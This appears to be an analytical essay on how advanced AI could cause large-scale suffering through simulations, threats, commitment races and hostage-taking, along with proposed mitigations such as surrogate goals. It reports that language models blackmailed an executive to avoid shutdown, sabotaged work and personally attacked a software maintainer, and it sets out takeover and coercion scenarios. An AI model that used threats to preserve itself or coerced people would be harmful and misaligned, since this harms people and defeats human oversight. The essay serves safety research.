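But an AI that wanted to save resources would take shortcuts. Suppose the path to intelligence has three stages, each with a 1 in 100 chance of success. Instead of running a million whole histories, the AI could estimate the chance at each stage separately, using a few hundred runs that start where the previous stage ended. It could also replace most of the insects with equations for how fast they breed and how much they eat, as ecologists do. Both shortcuts would greatly reduce the suffering, although the AI would take them only to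 save computing power.

### Coarse models

Similar shortcuts might work for people. Weather forecasters predict rain without tracking individual molecules, and pollsters predict elections without modelling anyone's brain. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model. The model then predicted each person's answers to a standard social survey, 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

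A two-hour interview reveals almost nothing about a person's neurons, so the result suggests that an AI could predict a lot about people without simulating their brains. But survey answers are fairly stable, and language models have learned from a vast amount of writing by people with similar opinions. Predicting how someone would act in an unprecedented emergency may require much more detail.

A coarse model of a person might also be conscious. Arbital, a website that published essays on AI alignment, notes that an efficient model might represent a range of possible people rather than one in particular. Such a model could leave out individual neurons and still perform enough of a person's computations to be conscious.

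Uncertainty can also increase the number of simulated minds. Small errors in measuring the weather grow quickly, so forecasters run the same model dozens of times from slightly different starting points. An AI that couldn't measure a person's brain exactly might simulate it many times in the same way, and each run could be a separate mind facing the same frightening situation.

The reply that an AI would delete its simulations is limited in a similar way. Deletion shortens each life, but the total suffering also depends on how many simulations the AI runs. A million simulations that each suffer for a minute contain as much suffering as one that suffers equally intensely for almost two years. Deletion also frees computing power for the next simulation, so it reduces the total only if the AI eventually runs out of questions worth asking.

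### How much detail prediction needs

Adding detail to a model improves its predictions, but beyond some level the improvement is too small to justify the extra computing. Simulations run for prediction will contain suffering only if a model begins to suffer at a lower level of detail than that.

Greater intelligence could move *P* in either direction. A better theory of human behaviour would give the same accuracy with less detail, but cheaper computing would make it worthwhile to add detail for a tiny gain in accuracy. *P* also depends on what the AI is trying to predict. It might predict how many people in a city would flee with a few equations, but need a very detailed model of the one engineer who could shut it down.

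Researchers can measure *P* for some questions by adding detail to a model until its predictions stop improving. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model of a fruit fly's brain with more than 125,000 neurons. They used the real wiring but treated each neuron as a very simple unit, and the model still correctly predicted which neurons make the fly extend its mouthparts to feed. This suggests that researchers can make some predictions without modeling the chemistry inside each cell, although this model included nearly every neuron.

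There is no comparable way to measure *S*. If suffering requires the brain's chemistry, even a very accurate simulation would feel nothing. If it requires only that a system represent itself as being in a bad state, an accurate model of a frightened person might suffer, because people act partly on how they think they are doing.

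## Threats and why they are sometimes carried out

Threats are the only case in which suffering can be useful to an indifferent agent precisely because it is bad for someone. A threat puts no pressure on people if nobody minds the harm, so an AI that makes threats can't easily switch to a painless substitute. An AI that hurts people in an experiment, by contrast, would lose nothing by using a painless method that gave the same answer.

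A threat is a commitment to harm another party unless it complies, where carrying out the harm has some downside for the threatener. A gang that tells a restaurant owner it will smash his windows unless he pays is making a threat, since smashing them brings in no money and might get a gang member arrested.

The target of a threat has to care about the harm, but someone else may suffer it. A kidnapper, for example, threatens a child to get money from her parents. An AI that wanted only paperclips would not care about the child, so a rival would do better to threaten its factories. Threats of suffering work only on those who mind suffering, such as ordinary people or an AI that had been successfully taught to care about people. A misaligned AI could pressure such a target by hurting people it held captive or by creating minds to hurt.

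### What a threat is worth

Take a threat whose success is worth 10 to the threatener, and suppose that carrying out the harm would cost it 2. If the target complies with probability *p*, the threat is worth

10*p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 12*p* − 2,

which is positive when *p* is greater than 1/6. Making no threat is worth 0.

| Chance that the target complies | Value of the threat | Worth making? | Share of threats that end in harm |
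|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | No | No threats |
| 0.1 | −0.8 | No | No threats |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | Yes | 80% |
| 0.5 | 4 | Yes | 50% |
| 0.9 | 8.8 | Yes | 10% |
| 1 | 10 | Yes | None |

If the probability of compliance is 0.5, the threatener does well on average even though half of its threats end in harm. Nobody gets hurt if the target is certain to comply, or if it is so stubborn that threatening it isn't worthwhile. Harm is most frequent when the probability is just above 1/6, where the threat is barely worth making and almost five in six targets refuse.

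The formula doesn't include the victims' suffering, which matters to an indifferent threatener only because a worse harm may make the target more likely to comply. If torture takes no more resources than smashing windows, the threatener therefore has a reason to choose torture. For an AI that controlled a star, the loss from carrying out a threat might be only 0.1 instead of 2. Making the threat would then be worthwhile whenever the chance of compliance was above about 1%, so the AI could gain overall even if 98% of its threats ended in harm.

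A threatener gains from the targets who comply, and inflicting suffering on the others is part of what it takes to get that compliance. This differs from the waste argument, in which torment uses resources and gains nothing.

### Credibility and commitment

These figures depend on the threatener carrying out its threat when the target refuses, but by then it has no obvious reason to, since it can no longer get the 10 and harming the target would leave it 2 worse off. A target that works this out will expect the threatener to back down and will refuse, which makes the threat pointless. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, mentions a friend who as a toddler used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. Her parents had little to fear, since she would have to breathe sooner or later.

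A threatener can solve this problem by making itself unable to back down, or worse off if it does. Criminals often rely on reputation. If a gang expects to make five more threats worth 4 each, spending 2 on smashing windows today protects 20 in future income.

In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver can win by removing his own option to swerve, for example by throwing his steering wheel out of the window, but only if the other driver notices in time to swerve.

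Kokotajlo thinks AIs would find commitment much easier than people do. A person can't become implacable just by deciding to, but an AI might be able to do so by altering its own code. An AI could also delegate the commitment to a smaller program bound by instructions that the other side can check. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton suggests that an AI might let its counterparts inspect copies of it until they were satisfied about what it had committed to do.

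Once the target has refused, both sides would prefer that the threat not be carried out, since the threatener would be better off by 2 and the target would escape the harm. A person who was bluffing could back down at this point, but an AI that has bound itself can't, because the commitment that made its threat believable also requires it to follow through.

Clifton warns that slightly better commitment could increase the losses from conflict by encouraging more threats. In the table, if better commitment raised the chance of compliance from 0.1 to 0.5, a threatener that had made no threats would start making them, and half of those threats would end in harm. Harm would become rare again only when nearly every target complied.

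### Why rational parties fail to settle

Political scientists have studied a similar puzzle about war. Imagine that two equally strong states both claim land worth 100, and that a war would do 20 worth of damage to each. Each expects to get 50 − 20 = 30 from fighting, so any division that gives both more than 30 is better for both than war. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon (1995) argued that such a settlement exists under very broad conditions, and that essentially two things can stop rational leaders from reaching it. They may have private information and a reason to misrepresent it, or they may be unable to commit to keeping the agreement. Clifton applies this analysis to AIs and adds a third cause, which is that each side may make commitments before it knows the other's.

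Private information can explain why a threatener would make threats that succeed only half the time. Perhaps half of its targets would always comply and half never would, and it can't tell them apart. If it could, it would threaten only those who would comply, and nobody would get hurt. The stubborn targets would like to identify themselves, but the threatener would have little reason to believe them, because the others would claim to be stubborn too.

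Uncertainty about which targets will comply also affects how much a threatener demands. Suppose it could ask for something worth 4, which 90% of targets would hand over, or something worth 10, which only half would, and that it loses 2 whenever it carries out a threat. The smaller demand is then worth 3.4 on average and the larger one 4, so the threatener makes the larger demand, even though it has to carry out five times as many threats.

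AIs might be able to reveal private information safely by making copies of themselves that inspect each other and report back only what is needed to reach a deal. Clifton gives reasons why this might fail. In the early stages of a race between AIs, neither side might have time to build a more transparent successor. Early AIs might also be able to start a destructive conflict before they could inspect each other well enough to prevent one. Much later, a civilisation of AIs might be so complicated that others could find out how willing it was to fight only by running simulations that take a lot of computation.

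Blackmail can fail because the threatener can't commit to a settlement. If the target would lose 10 by complying and 50 if the threat were carried out, it would comply with a single demand. But if it expects five more demands like the first, complying with them all would mean losing 60, so it does better to refuse the first. The threatener would like to promise to make no more demands, but the target has no reason to believe it. Clifton suggests that two AIs could avoid this problem by jointly building a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty.

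*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* argues that both of Fearon's mechanisms are especially likely to operate between people and AIs. It is hard to measure what an AI can do or to interpret how it works, and AIs and people may analyse the same information differently. Changes in their relative power could also make it hard for either side to trust the other to keep a bargain.

### Committing too early

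Two AIs could end up in a fight even if each was perfectly able to keep its word. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), from the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource. If each needs time to verify what the other has done, both might lock in the demand before learning that the demands are incompatible.

Neither AI has to reason badly for this to happen. Suppose that if only one commits, it gets 60% and the other accepts 40%. If neither commits, they share equally, and if both do, they fight and get nothing. An AI that thinks there is a 10% chance that the other has already committed expects 0.9 × 60 = 54% from committing and 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 40 = 49% from waiting. If both AIs think this, both will commit and get nothing. Committing has the higher expected payoff whenever an AI thinks the chance that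 the other has committed is below 20%.

An agent that looks only at consequences will adapt to any commitment it knows about, so two such agents each have a reason to commit before learning of the other's commitment. Kokotajlo calls this a commitment race. The outcome depends on which agent learns of the other's commitment, not on which committed first. Committing sooner leaves each agent less time to think about what to commit to.

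In one of his examples, two AIs, A and B, each commit to punishing bullies but use different formulas to decide what counts as a fair request. The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain. Suppose the best available deals lie on a straight line from one in which A gains 6 and B gains 10 to one in which A gains 10 and B gains nothing. Under the Nash formula, A gains 6 and B gains 10, while under the Kalai–Smorodinsky formula each gains about 7.1. If A uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky formula and asks for 7.1, B will see the request as bullying, which it has committed to punish.

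Kokotajlo argues that AIs might not avoid threats and costly fights, even though both are fairly rare among people today. He says AIs could make more devastating and more credible commitments, their victims might find it harder to retaliate, and reputation might restrain AIs less. He adds that brutal threats still occur among people, especially where nobody is in charge. But he says he isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem, and he does not present disaster as the default outcome.

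In April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* proposed that a superintelligence could resist such pressure by making its own commitment before simulating the other side. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but still thought the proposal might work for a narrower purpose, which was only to stop a small overlap between the two sides' demands from escalating into disaster.

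### Refusing every threat

If everyone knows that a target will never comply, threatening it has a value of −2 and is not worthwhile. Some decision theorists conclude that a sufficiently intelligent agent would refuse all threats and so would hardly ever receive one.

A target that considers only its present situation will comply once a threatener has bound itself to carry out the threat, because complying loses the target 10 and refusing loses it 50. This compliance is predictable, so it attracts the threat in the first place. Under functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares developed, an agent chooses as if it were deciding what its decision procedure does wherever anyone runs or accurately predicts that procedure. That includes the threatener's prediction, so the agent can prevent the threat from arising by refusing.

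*Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* suggests calling LessWrong-style decision theory "commitment theory", because it answers a different question from theories about which action is best once the situation is fixed. On this reading, refusing threats is a commitment that has to be believable in the same way as the threatener's.

Always refusing works less well if some threateners don't respond to the target's policy. They might have misjudged the target, or committed themselves before they knew anything about it. Let *e* be the share of threateners that would make their threat whatever the target's policy. A target that always complies attracts every threatener and loses 10 each time. A target that always refuses loses 50 to each threatener in the share *e* and nothing to the rest, so its average loss is 50*e*. Refusing is better as long as *e* is below 20%.

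If 10% of threateners carry out their threats when refused, refusing halves the target's average loss, from 10 to 5. But no threats would have been carried out if the target had always complied. If the threatened harm is the torture of captives, all of the torture results from the policy that is best for the target. This comparison favours compliance too much, because easy success would encourage more agents to make threats. Even so, a policy that is good for the target can be terrible for the people it cares about, unless the target gives their suffering full weight when choosing.

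Under a less rigid policy, the target complies just rarely enough to make threats unprofitable. With the original figures, a target could comply 15% of the time, which would make the threat worth 12 × 0.15 − 2 = −0.2. The same idea applies to disagreements about fairness. If a target thinks an equal split is fair and the other side demands 60%, it can accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The demander then expects slightly less than 50% and would have done better to ask for half. The two sides can therefore disagree about what is fair and still sometimes reach a deal.

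A commenter on the Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda expected smart agents to solve the problem with such a policy. DiGiovanni replied that this shows only that threatening someone known to have the policy would be irrational. The threatener may have committed itself earlier, when it reasonably expected the target to behave differently.

A threatener could also copy the target's reasoning. If the target can benefit from being known to refuse every threat, the threatener can benefit from being known to threaten whatever the target's policy is. Decision theory alone doesn't settle which should give way. That depends on what each can predict about the other, and when. Refusal works very well if the threatener is sure to learn the target's policy before committing, but if both commit without knowing the other's policy, refusal can lead to the harm the target hoped to prevent.

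### Surrogate goals

Threatened harm has to be bad for someone, but the target of a threat could arrange to mind something harmless, which could then take the place of suffering. A surrogate goal is an extra goal that the owner of an AI agent gives it so that others will threaten that goal instead of anything the owner cares about. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann named it in a blog post in 2017.

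*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) describes a businessman, Bob, who lets an AI agent make some of his decisions. His competitor Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business unless he leaves the local market. Bob could tell his agent to care just as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on those advertisements. Alice could then threaten to burn the money instead. She would be as likely to get her way as before, but if the agent refused and she carried out the threat, Bob would lose nothing.

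With the earlier figures and a 50% chance of compliance, the target's owner loses 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 50 = 30 on average from a threat. If the threatener switches to the surrogate, the owner's average loss falls to 5, all of it from complying. The threatener expects to gain 4 either way, so it has no reason to object to the switch or to make it. A small incentive would be enough to change that. If the threatener lost 1.9 instead of 2 by carrying out the surrogate threat, it would expect to gain 4.05 and would prefer the surrogate.

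A policy of refusing every demand leaves the threatener worse off, so the threatener has a reason to get around the policy or to commit first. An agent with a surrogate goal avoids that contest, and doesn't have to work out in advance who would have won or which demands were fair.

The agent has to respond to the surrogate threat exactly as it would to the real one. If it secretly didn't mind Alice burning her money, it would refuse more often, and she would go back to the advertisements. She also has to know about the surrogate goal and believe the agent has it. A threatener that wanted its target to suffer for its own sake would have no reason to switch to the surrogate threat.

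### Testing surrogate goals in language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could be made to treat the two kinds of threat alike. They used GPT-4 to help write 101 scenarios, each with an alternative version. In one scenario, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory or face damaging rumours. In the alternative version, the company threatens to burn an equal amount of its own money instead. They sampled each model 20 times per scenario to see how often it complied.

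They first had to give the models some ordinary good sense about threats. In early trials, some models never complied, which would have made the test trivial. Even strong models often complied with pointless threats as readily as with real ones, so the researchers added instructions telling them not to. (One of the pointless threats was to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas.)

Simply describing the surrogate goal in the prompt worked badly. Retraining a model on examples worked much better, and a three-step procedure did almost as well. In separate requests, the researchers asked the model whether the scenario contained a surrogate threat, then asked it to rewrite any such threat as the ordinary one. They then asked it to respond to the rewritten version, using a prompt that didn't mention surrogate goals. This procedure also had the fewest side effects. In unrelated situations where someone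 could stop money from burning, it changed the models' behaviour by about 1% to 5%, compared with about 9% for the retrained models.

The experiments show that an agent can imitate concern for a harmless surrogate goal fairly precisely without becoming obsessed with it. But the models were old and could only comply or refuse. The researchers also didn't test whether a real opponent would believe the agent had this goal and switch to threatening it, which must happen for the goal to protect anyone.

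### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off whatever strategies they started with. "Safe" refers to this guarantee. The agents only have to agree on a less destructive way to handle disagreement, which they can do without agreeing on a fair deal.

Another kind of safe Pareto improvement works by renegotiation. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni and colleagues (2024) study agents that act through programs that can read each other. Each program first bargains as it otherwise would. If the result would be a conflict and the other program can also renegotiate, each proposes an outcome that is better for both, and they adopt it if their proposals match. Under certain conditions, no agent is worse off than if it had fully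 conceded to the other's demands. Two AIs that had each locked in a demand for 60% would then each get at least 40% instead of going to war.

The main danger is that less damaging conflict could encourage bigger demands, much as insurance can encourage carelessness. An AI that expected to get at least 40% might demand 70%. Its opponent would foresee this and might refuse to take part. The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda lists two possible conditions that would stop agents from inflating their demands, but it leaves open which is needed.

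The agenda says that surrogate goals arguably work only if agents adopt them before making any other bargaining commitments. An agent that already has a surrogate goal when it decides what to demand stands to lose from threats, so it has a reason not to demand too much. A developer could accidentally prevent an AI from adopting a surrogate goal by forbidding it to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed all humans, nobody could approve the change.

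In some cases, it may also be hard to compute whether a safe Pareto improvement exists. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies this problem in several settings. It gives efficient methods for some cases and proves that others belong to classes of problems for which nobody knows an efficient general method.

The agenda nevertheless predicts that advanced AIs will use such methods by default, since everyone involved stands to gain. If so, superintelligent agents may carry out very few harmful threats. The remaining risk comes mostly from early mistakes that prevent AIs from using these methods, such as a hasty commitment by an immature AI. The people best placed to prevent those mistakes may have to do so before AIs can help much, since the agenda reports that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about these ideas.

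### Language models and blackmail

In June 2025, Anthropic published experiments in which language models resorted to blackmail. Researchers gave 16 models from several companies access to the email account of a fictional firm. A model would learn from the messages that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and replace it with a system that had different goals, and that he was having an affair. In the main version, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. When the researchers removed both the planned replacement and the conflict over goals, the blackmail stopped.

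The models used the prospect of the executive's distress as a means of staying in operation, not as an end in itself, which is the pattern the threat model describes. Sending an email takes almost no effort, so even a small chance of success would make such a threat worthwhile.

The experiments measured only whether a model would make a threat, not whether it would carry one out. The executive could also have reasoned that the model could not reveal anything once he had shut it down. The model had no way to commit itself to the threat, such as by scheduling a message to go out after the shutdown unless the model cancelled it.

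The set-up was also highly artificial. The researchers combined a compromising secret with a deadline and left few other ways to avoid the shutdown, so the rates are weak evidence of how often models would blackmail anyone in ordinary use. Models may behave differently when they suspect a test. Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it wrote that it believed the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it wrote that it thought it was being evaluated.

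In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) attributed the behavior to the company's safety training, which at the time consisted mostly of ordinary conversations and did not prepare models to act on their own with tools. In the test, models tended to treat the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behave as AIs do in fiction. In a related test of research sabotage, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

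This supports the objection that the models were partly playing a role, but a threat made in character can still frighten someone. If the behaviour comes from training text about AIs, it is also poor evidence that a goal-directed system would work out the value of threats for itself.

Retraining reduced the behaviour substantially. Kutasov and colleagues measured an average misbehaviour rate of 22% for Claude Sonnet 4 across three tests, including the one for blackmail. Training it on about 10,000 examples in which an AI turned down similar temptations lowered the rate only to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on a much smaller set of conversations in which the AI advised people about their own ethical dilemmas lowered it to about 1%. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to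 follow and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

A low score on this test can be misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero after Anthropic trained it on situations resembling the test. In situations unlike those in its training, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not receive that training.

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) ran new simulations on models from six companies. Some models sabotaged work or helped users commit fraud. The researchers searched deliberately for failures, so they caution against using the failure rates to rank models.

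They also describe a case from outside the laboratory. A volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, widely used software for drawing charts, rejected a contribution from an autonomous AI agent. The agent then published an article attacking him personally, to pressure him into changing his mind. It had not given him a choice first, so he could not have avoided the harm by complying.

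## Humans as hostages between powerful agents

A misaligned AI that has no other use for people might keep some of them hostage because another agent cares about them. It could threaten to hurt them unless that agent handed over territory or computing hardware, or promised not to attack.

In *The Diplomacy of Violence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling observed that inflicting suffering "gains nothing and saves nothing directly" and can only make people act to avoid it. According to an account he cites, Genghis Khan at first killed the people he defeated because he thought they would always be dangerous. Later he forced captives, including women, children and old men, to march ahead of his army as the first victims of any resistance. Soares expects an AI to kill everyone for much the same reason Khan first did, to avoid leaving clever enemies behind. But if the AI faced a rival who cared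 about people, it might find them more useful alive.

### The conditions for taking hostages

Five things have to be true before hostages are worth taking:

1. Another powerful agent exists, with something the AI wants and can't simply take.
2. That agent cares what happens to the people.
3. The AI can communicate with it and prove what it is doing to them.
4. What the AI demands is worth more than the resources it spends on holding people.
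5. The other agent might comply.

The AI has to prove more than the harm itself. Schelling points out that the target must also understand what it is supposed to do and believe that doing it will stop the pain. If the target expects the AI to torment the captives regardless, it has no reason to give anything up.

Feeding human hostages would take few resources. If an AI controlled the Sun and demanded something worth a millionth of the Sun's output, a two-in-a-billion chance of success would be enough to justify the energy needed to feed all eight billion people. Guarding them would take much more, because an agent with something worth demanding could probably also attack. The AI might therefore hold a few thousand people in one fortified place and let the rest die.

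A target known to refuse every threat would give the AI no reason to take hostages, but the AI might have to decide whether to take them before it learned the target's policy.

If each of the five conditions had a 50% chance of holding given that the earlier ones held, all five would hold about 3% of the time. Nobody has good estimates of the real chances, which depend heavily on who the other agent is.

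### Who the other agent could be

Early in a takeover, the target could be a government that still controlled something the AI needed, such as chip factories. In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano suggested that weak AIs might make threats, and carry them out, to get people to back down. For example, an AI could cut off a city's water. A government cares about its citizens, can see what is happening to them and can reply within minutes, so most of the conditions would hold. Millions of people might suffer, but the threats would probably end once the AI had won or lost, which would keep the total suffering far below that of an s-risk.

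An AI that cared about people would have more to give up to a hostage-taker. Such a target would exist only if developers aligned one AI but failed to align another, and both became powerful before either controlled the world. The two might then divide the solar system and remain rivals for a very long time.

An AI spreading through space might also meet a civilisation from elsewhere. *Why ASI might preserve its progenitors* discusses this possibility using a model by Hanson, in which humanity may have appeared early and many expanding civilisations are still to come. The AI might not learn for millions of years whether any of them cared about humans. In the meantime, it could store scans of people's brains instead of keeping anyone conscious, and run the scans only if it found a civilisation to threaten. A stored scan experiences nothing, so any suffering would begin when the AI ran it.

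Some decision theorists think that agents could even bargain without contact, if each could accurately predict what the other would do. An AI might then torment people because it expected a humane agent in another universe to foresee this and give something up to prevent it. This is the least plausible case, because the humane agent could never inspect the captives and could avoid the threat by not working out what distant AIs were threatening.

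### How a humane AI adds to the danger

Threatening to make people suffer works only against an agent that cares about their suffering. If two AIs that were indifferent to people fought, both would probably treat people as obstacles or raw material, but if one of the AIs cared about people, the other would have a reason to capture them and perhaps hurt them. People would also have a protector, and many more of them might survive and live well, but some could end up worse off than if they had died.

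An AI that cares about people could try to hide its concern, but that would be difficult while it was defending them, and its developers would probably have published the values they trained it to have. Hiding its concern would also prevent it from offering anything in exchange for captives' good treatment.

A crude count suggests that partial success at alignment could create more opportunities for hostage-taking than either complete failure or complete success. Suppose there are ten equally powerful AIs, each either humane or indifferent. If one is humane, nine others could threaten it. If five are humane, there are 25 pairs in which an indifferent AI could threaten a humane one. With nine humane AIs the number falls back to nine, and with none or all ten humane, there are no such pairs. The count is crude because humane AIs could defend one another and a single group of hostages would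 put pressure on all of them.

A single dominant AI would have almost nobody to extort. Schelling says that a country with enough force can take what it wants without bargaining, and the same would be true of such an AI. It could still have reason to extort distant civilisations and agents it could reach only by prediction. It might also threaten some people to control others, since force alone can't make anyone cooperate. Schelling's example is the painful hold that makes a prisoner walk to jail. An AI without enough robots could threaten a technician's children to make him repair a power station, but once it had the robots it would no longer need his cooperation.

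This doesn't make a takeover by one misaligned AI desirable, since it would probably kill nearly everyone. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which ranks several kinds of deliberately caused suffering among the largest s-risks in expectation, instead favours designing powerful AIs to be more cooperative.

### Threatening death or suffering

Killing a hostage ends the captor's leverage over that hostage's protector, whereas a captor can hurt the same hostage many times, increase the pain gradually and stop when the agent it is coercing gives in. Schelling notes that people often demonstrate their power to hurt by using some of it, which is easier with pain than with death.

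A target might give up 40 units of resources to save a captive's life and 5 for each year of torture she is spared. The captor could then extract at most 40 units by threatening to kill her, but more by threatening to torture her if the target believed the torture would last more than eight years. On fast enough hardware, a simulated captive could live through those years in an afternoon.

Threatening suffering also works better than threatening death if the target can restore the dead. An AI with recent scans of everyone's brain might regard a captive's death as the loss of a few weeks of memories, but it couldn't undo a month of agony. And if the target expects the captor to kill its prisoners anyway, a threat to kill them gives the target no reason to comply.

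Threatening to kill captives gives more leverage than threatening to make them suffer if they are the last living humans and the target cares most about the survival of the species. Extreme suffering can also backfire, because a humane AI that saw no way to free people in agony might destroy the place that held them, ending both their pain and the captor's leverage. A captor that foresaw this would have a reason to keep its captives' lives worth living, at least until the target refused its demands.

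### Paying an AI to treat people well

An agent that cares about people could also pay an AI to keep them in good condition, which would give even an indifferent AI a reason to make them comfortable. Soares accepts that an AI might plausibly save people's brain states and sell them to aliens, who might keep the people in something like a zoo.

*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) describes such an offer in detail. If humanity aligned its AI and spread through space, it could run many simulations of worlds like ours in which a misaligned AI had just taken over. Humanity would give ten real planets to any AI that spared the people in its simulation. An AI that had taken over the real Earth couldn't tell whether it was in one of these simulations, so it would have a reason to spare people too.

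An AI that spares the Earth gives up one planet if its world is real and gains ten if its world is simulated. If it values every planet equally, it should spare people when it thinks the chance of being in such a simulation is above 1 in 11. A much smaller chance would be enough if its goal is easy to satisfy, because one more planet is then worth little to it.

Matolcsi would give the AI more planets the better it treated people. He would give it the full ten for leaving everyone free and unharmed, and fewer in proportion to the number of people it killed. He would give it two if only some people survived in freedom, or if it killed everyone but ran copies of their minds and he had good reason to think the copies had similar experiences. The AI could earn another ten by also improving life on Earth in ways its inhabitants didn't oppose.

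Soares objects that humanity's failure may be so nearly certain that hardly any successful versions of us exist to make the offer. If success required 75 coincidences, each as likely as a coin landing heads, the chance would be about 1 in 4 × 10^22, and the survivors would struggle to buy even one star for everyone else. Matolcsi replies that the outcome was far less settled 200 years ago, so successful civilisations whose histories split from ours then could also make the offer. Soares also doubts that survivors would want to spend planets this way. That objection seems weaker, since a few people with a great many planets would be enough, and Matolcsi says that he himself would do it.

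An agent that pays an AI only to keep humans alive might get nothing beyond their survival. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt estimates that preserving the Earth would probably take less than a billionth of an AI's eventual resources, while keeping people only as computer emulations might take about a trillionth. An AI with a slight reason to keep people alive could boil the oceans and put everyone in shelters.

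An AI might also treat people well to protect its reputation. *Warning aliens about the dangerous AI we might create* proposes a message asking other civilisations to favour AIs that have treated their creators well. The message would help only if those civilisations could check an AI's account of its past.

An AI that keeps people alive to sell them could also use them as hostages. The two kinds of bargain differ in how the captives fare compared with a world where the other agent did not exist. People whose atoms the AI would otherwise have used are better off if it keeps them comfortable for a fee, but people are worse off if the AI hurts them only because someone will pay it to stop.

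A buyer could encourage good treatment by paying in instalments. Suppose it pays 1 unit for every year in which inspectors find people healthy and content, and the AI counts each year's payment as worth 1% less than the previous year's. The whole series is then worth 100 units to the AI. If mistreating people would end the payments, the AI would mistreat them only if it expected to extort more than 100 units that way.

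Greenblatt mentions that an AI might carry out threats against humans for another system that paid it, and thinks this would probably lead to outcomes worse than death. But he finds it unclear why any agent would want to do this to a powerless group.

### What kidnappers do to their hostages

Kidnapping gives some idea of how often captors harm people they could exchange for money or concessions. *American Hostages More Likely to Die than Others from the West* (Bergen, 2017) describes a study by the think tank New America of 1,185 Westerners whom terrorists, militants and pirates had taken hostage abroad since 2001. According to the American broadcaster PBS, the captors killed 90 of them, about 8%. Americans made up just under a fifth of the hostages but 41 of the 90 killed.

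Hostages from countries that paid ransoms fared much better than those from countries that refused. New America's *American Hostages More Likely to Remain in Captivity or Die* reports that jihadist groups freed eight in ten hostages from the European Union, but only one in four Americans and one in three Britons. New America also reports that 14 of the 15 Americans captured by ISIS or its close allies died, while 14 of the 16 continental Europeans went free. Refusal to pay probably explains part of the difference. But ISIS also used the killing of Americans as propaganda while the United States was bombing it, so a ransom might not have saved them all.

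Paying ransoms may lead to more kidnappings. *Study says paying terrorist kidnappers doesn't pay off* (Horner, 2016) reports that countries that negotiated faced up to 87% more kidnappings than those that did not pay. Todd Sandler, the study's senior author, said that each hostage freed this way led to roughly one new hostage. New America, by contrast, found no sign that kidnappers took disproportionate numbers of people from countries that made concessions.

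Kidnappers may seize whichever foreigners they can reach and find out later which government they have to deal with. If so, a policy of refusing their demands would prevent few kidnappings and leave more hostages dead. A superintelligence might be much better at learning the target's policy in advance, in which case refusing would protect people better than it does now.

A captor with several hostages can kill one to show that it is serious. According to War on the Rocks, militants hijacked TWA flight 847 in 1985, killed an American Navy diver and held 39 men while demanding that Israel release 766 prisoners. Three days after the Americans went free, Israel released a little under half of the prisoners, although officials denied any connection.

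A hostage's value can also prolong captivity. *U.S. Hostage Policy*, a thesis from the Naval Postgraduate School, found that captors who wanted a ransom held Americans twice as long as other hostages, and attributed this partly to the Americans' value as leverage. An AI could hold a digital captive for as long as it had power, which could be longer than a human lifetime.

Rescue attempts are dangerous too. New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* found that 20% of attempts to rescue hostages from jihadists were fatal to the hostage. Pierre Korkie, a South African held in Yemen, died in an American raid in 2014, hours before his captors were due to release him for a $200,000 ransom.

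Hostages have sometimes lived far better when both sides expected to keep dealing with each other. After England released the captured French king John II in 1360, French nobles, including his son Louis, remained in English custody as security for his ransom and lived much as other aristocrats did. They were treated this way also partly because both sides shared ideas about rank, which an indifferent AI would lack.

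The modern figures count deaths and releases but not beatings, hunger or fear, so they are a poor measure of how much hostages suffer. They are also a poor guide to the motives of an AI, which would not want revenge and would hurt people only if it expected to gain from it.

### Proving that a simulated hostage suffers

An AI that held no living people could create hostages by simulating them. These hostages would give it leverage only if the target believed the AI was running the simulations and the people in them could suffer.

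A recording of the captive in pain would prove very little, because an AI could fake it. The target could send questions for the captive to answer, as police do to check that a kidnapping victim is alive. But a mindless imitation might also answer correctly. For stronger proof, the target would have to inspect the AI's computers while the simulation ran, and the AI might refuse because an inspection could reveal its secrets.

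Even full access would show only what the program did, and whether a program can suffer is disputed. A target that cared only about biological humans would ignore simulations.

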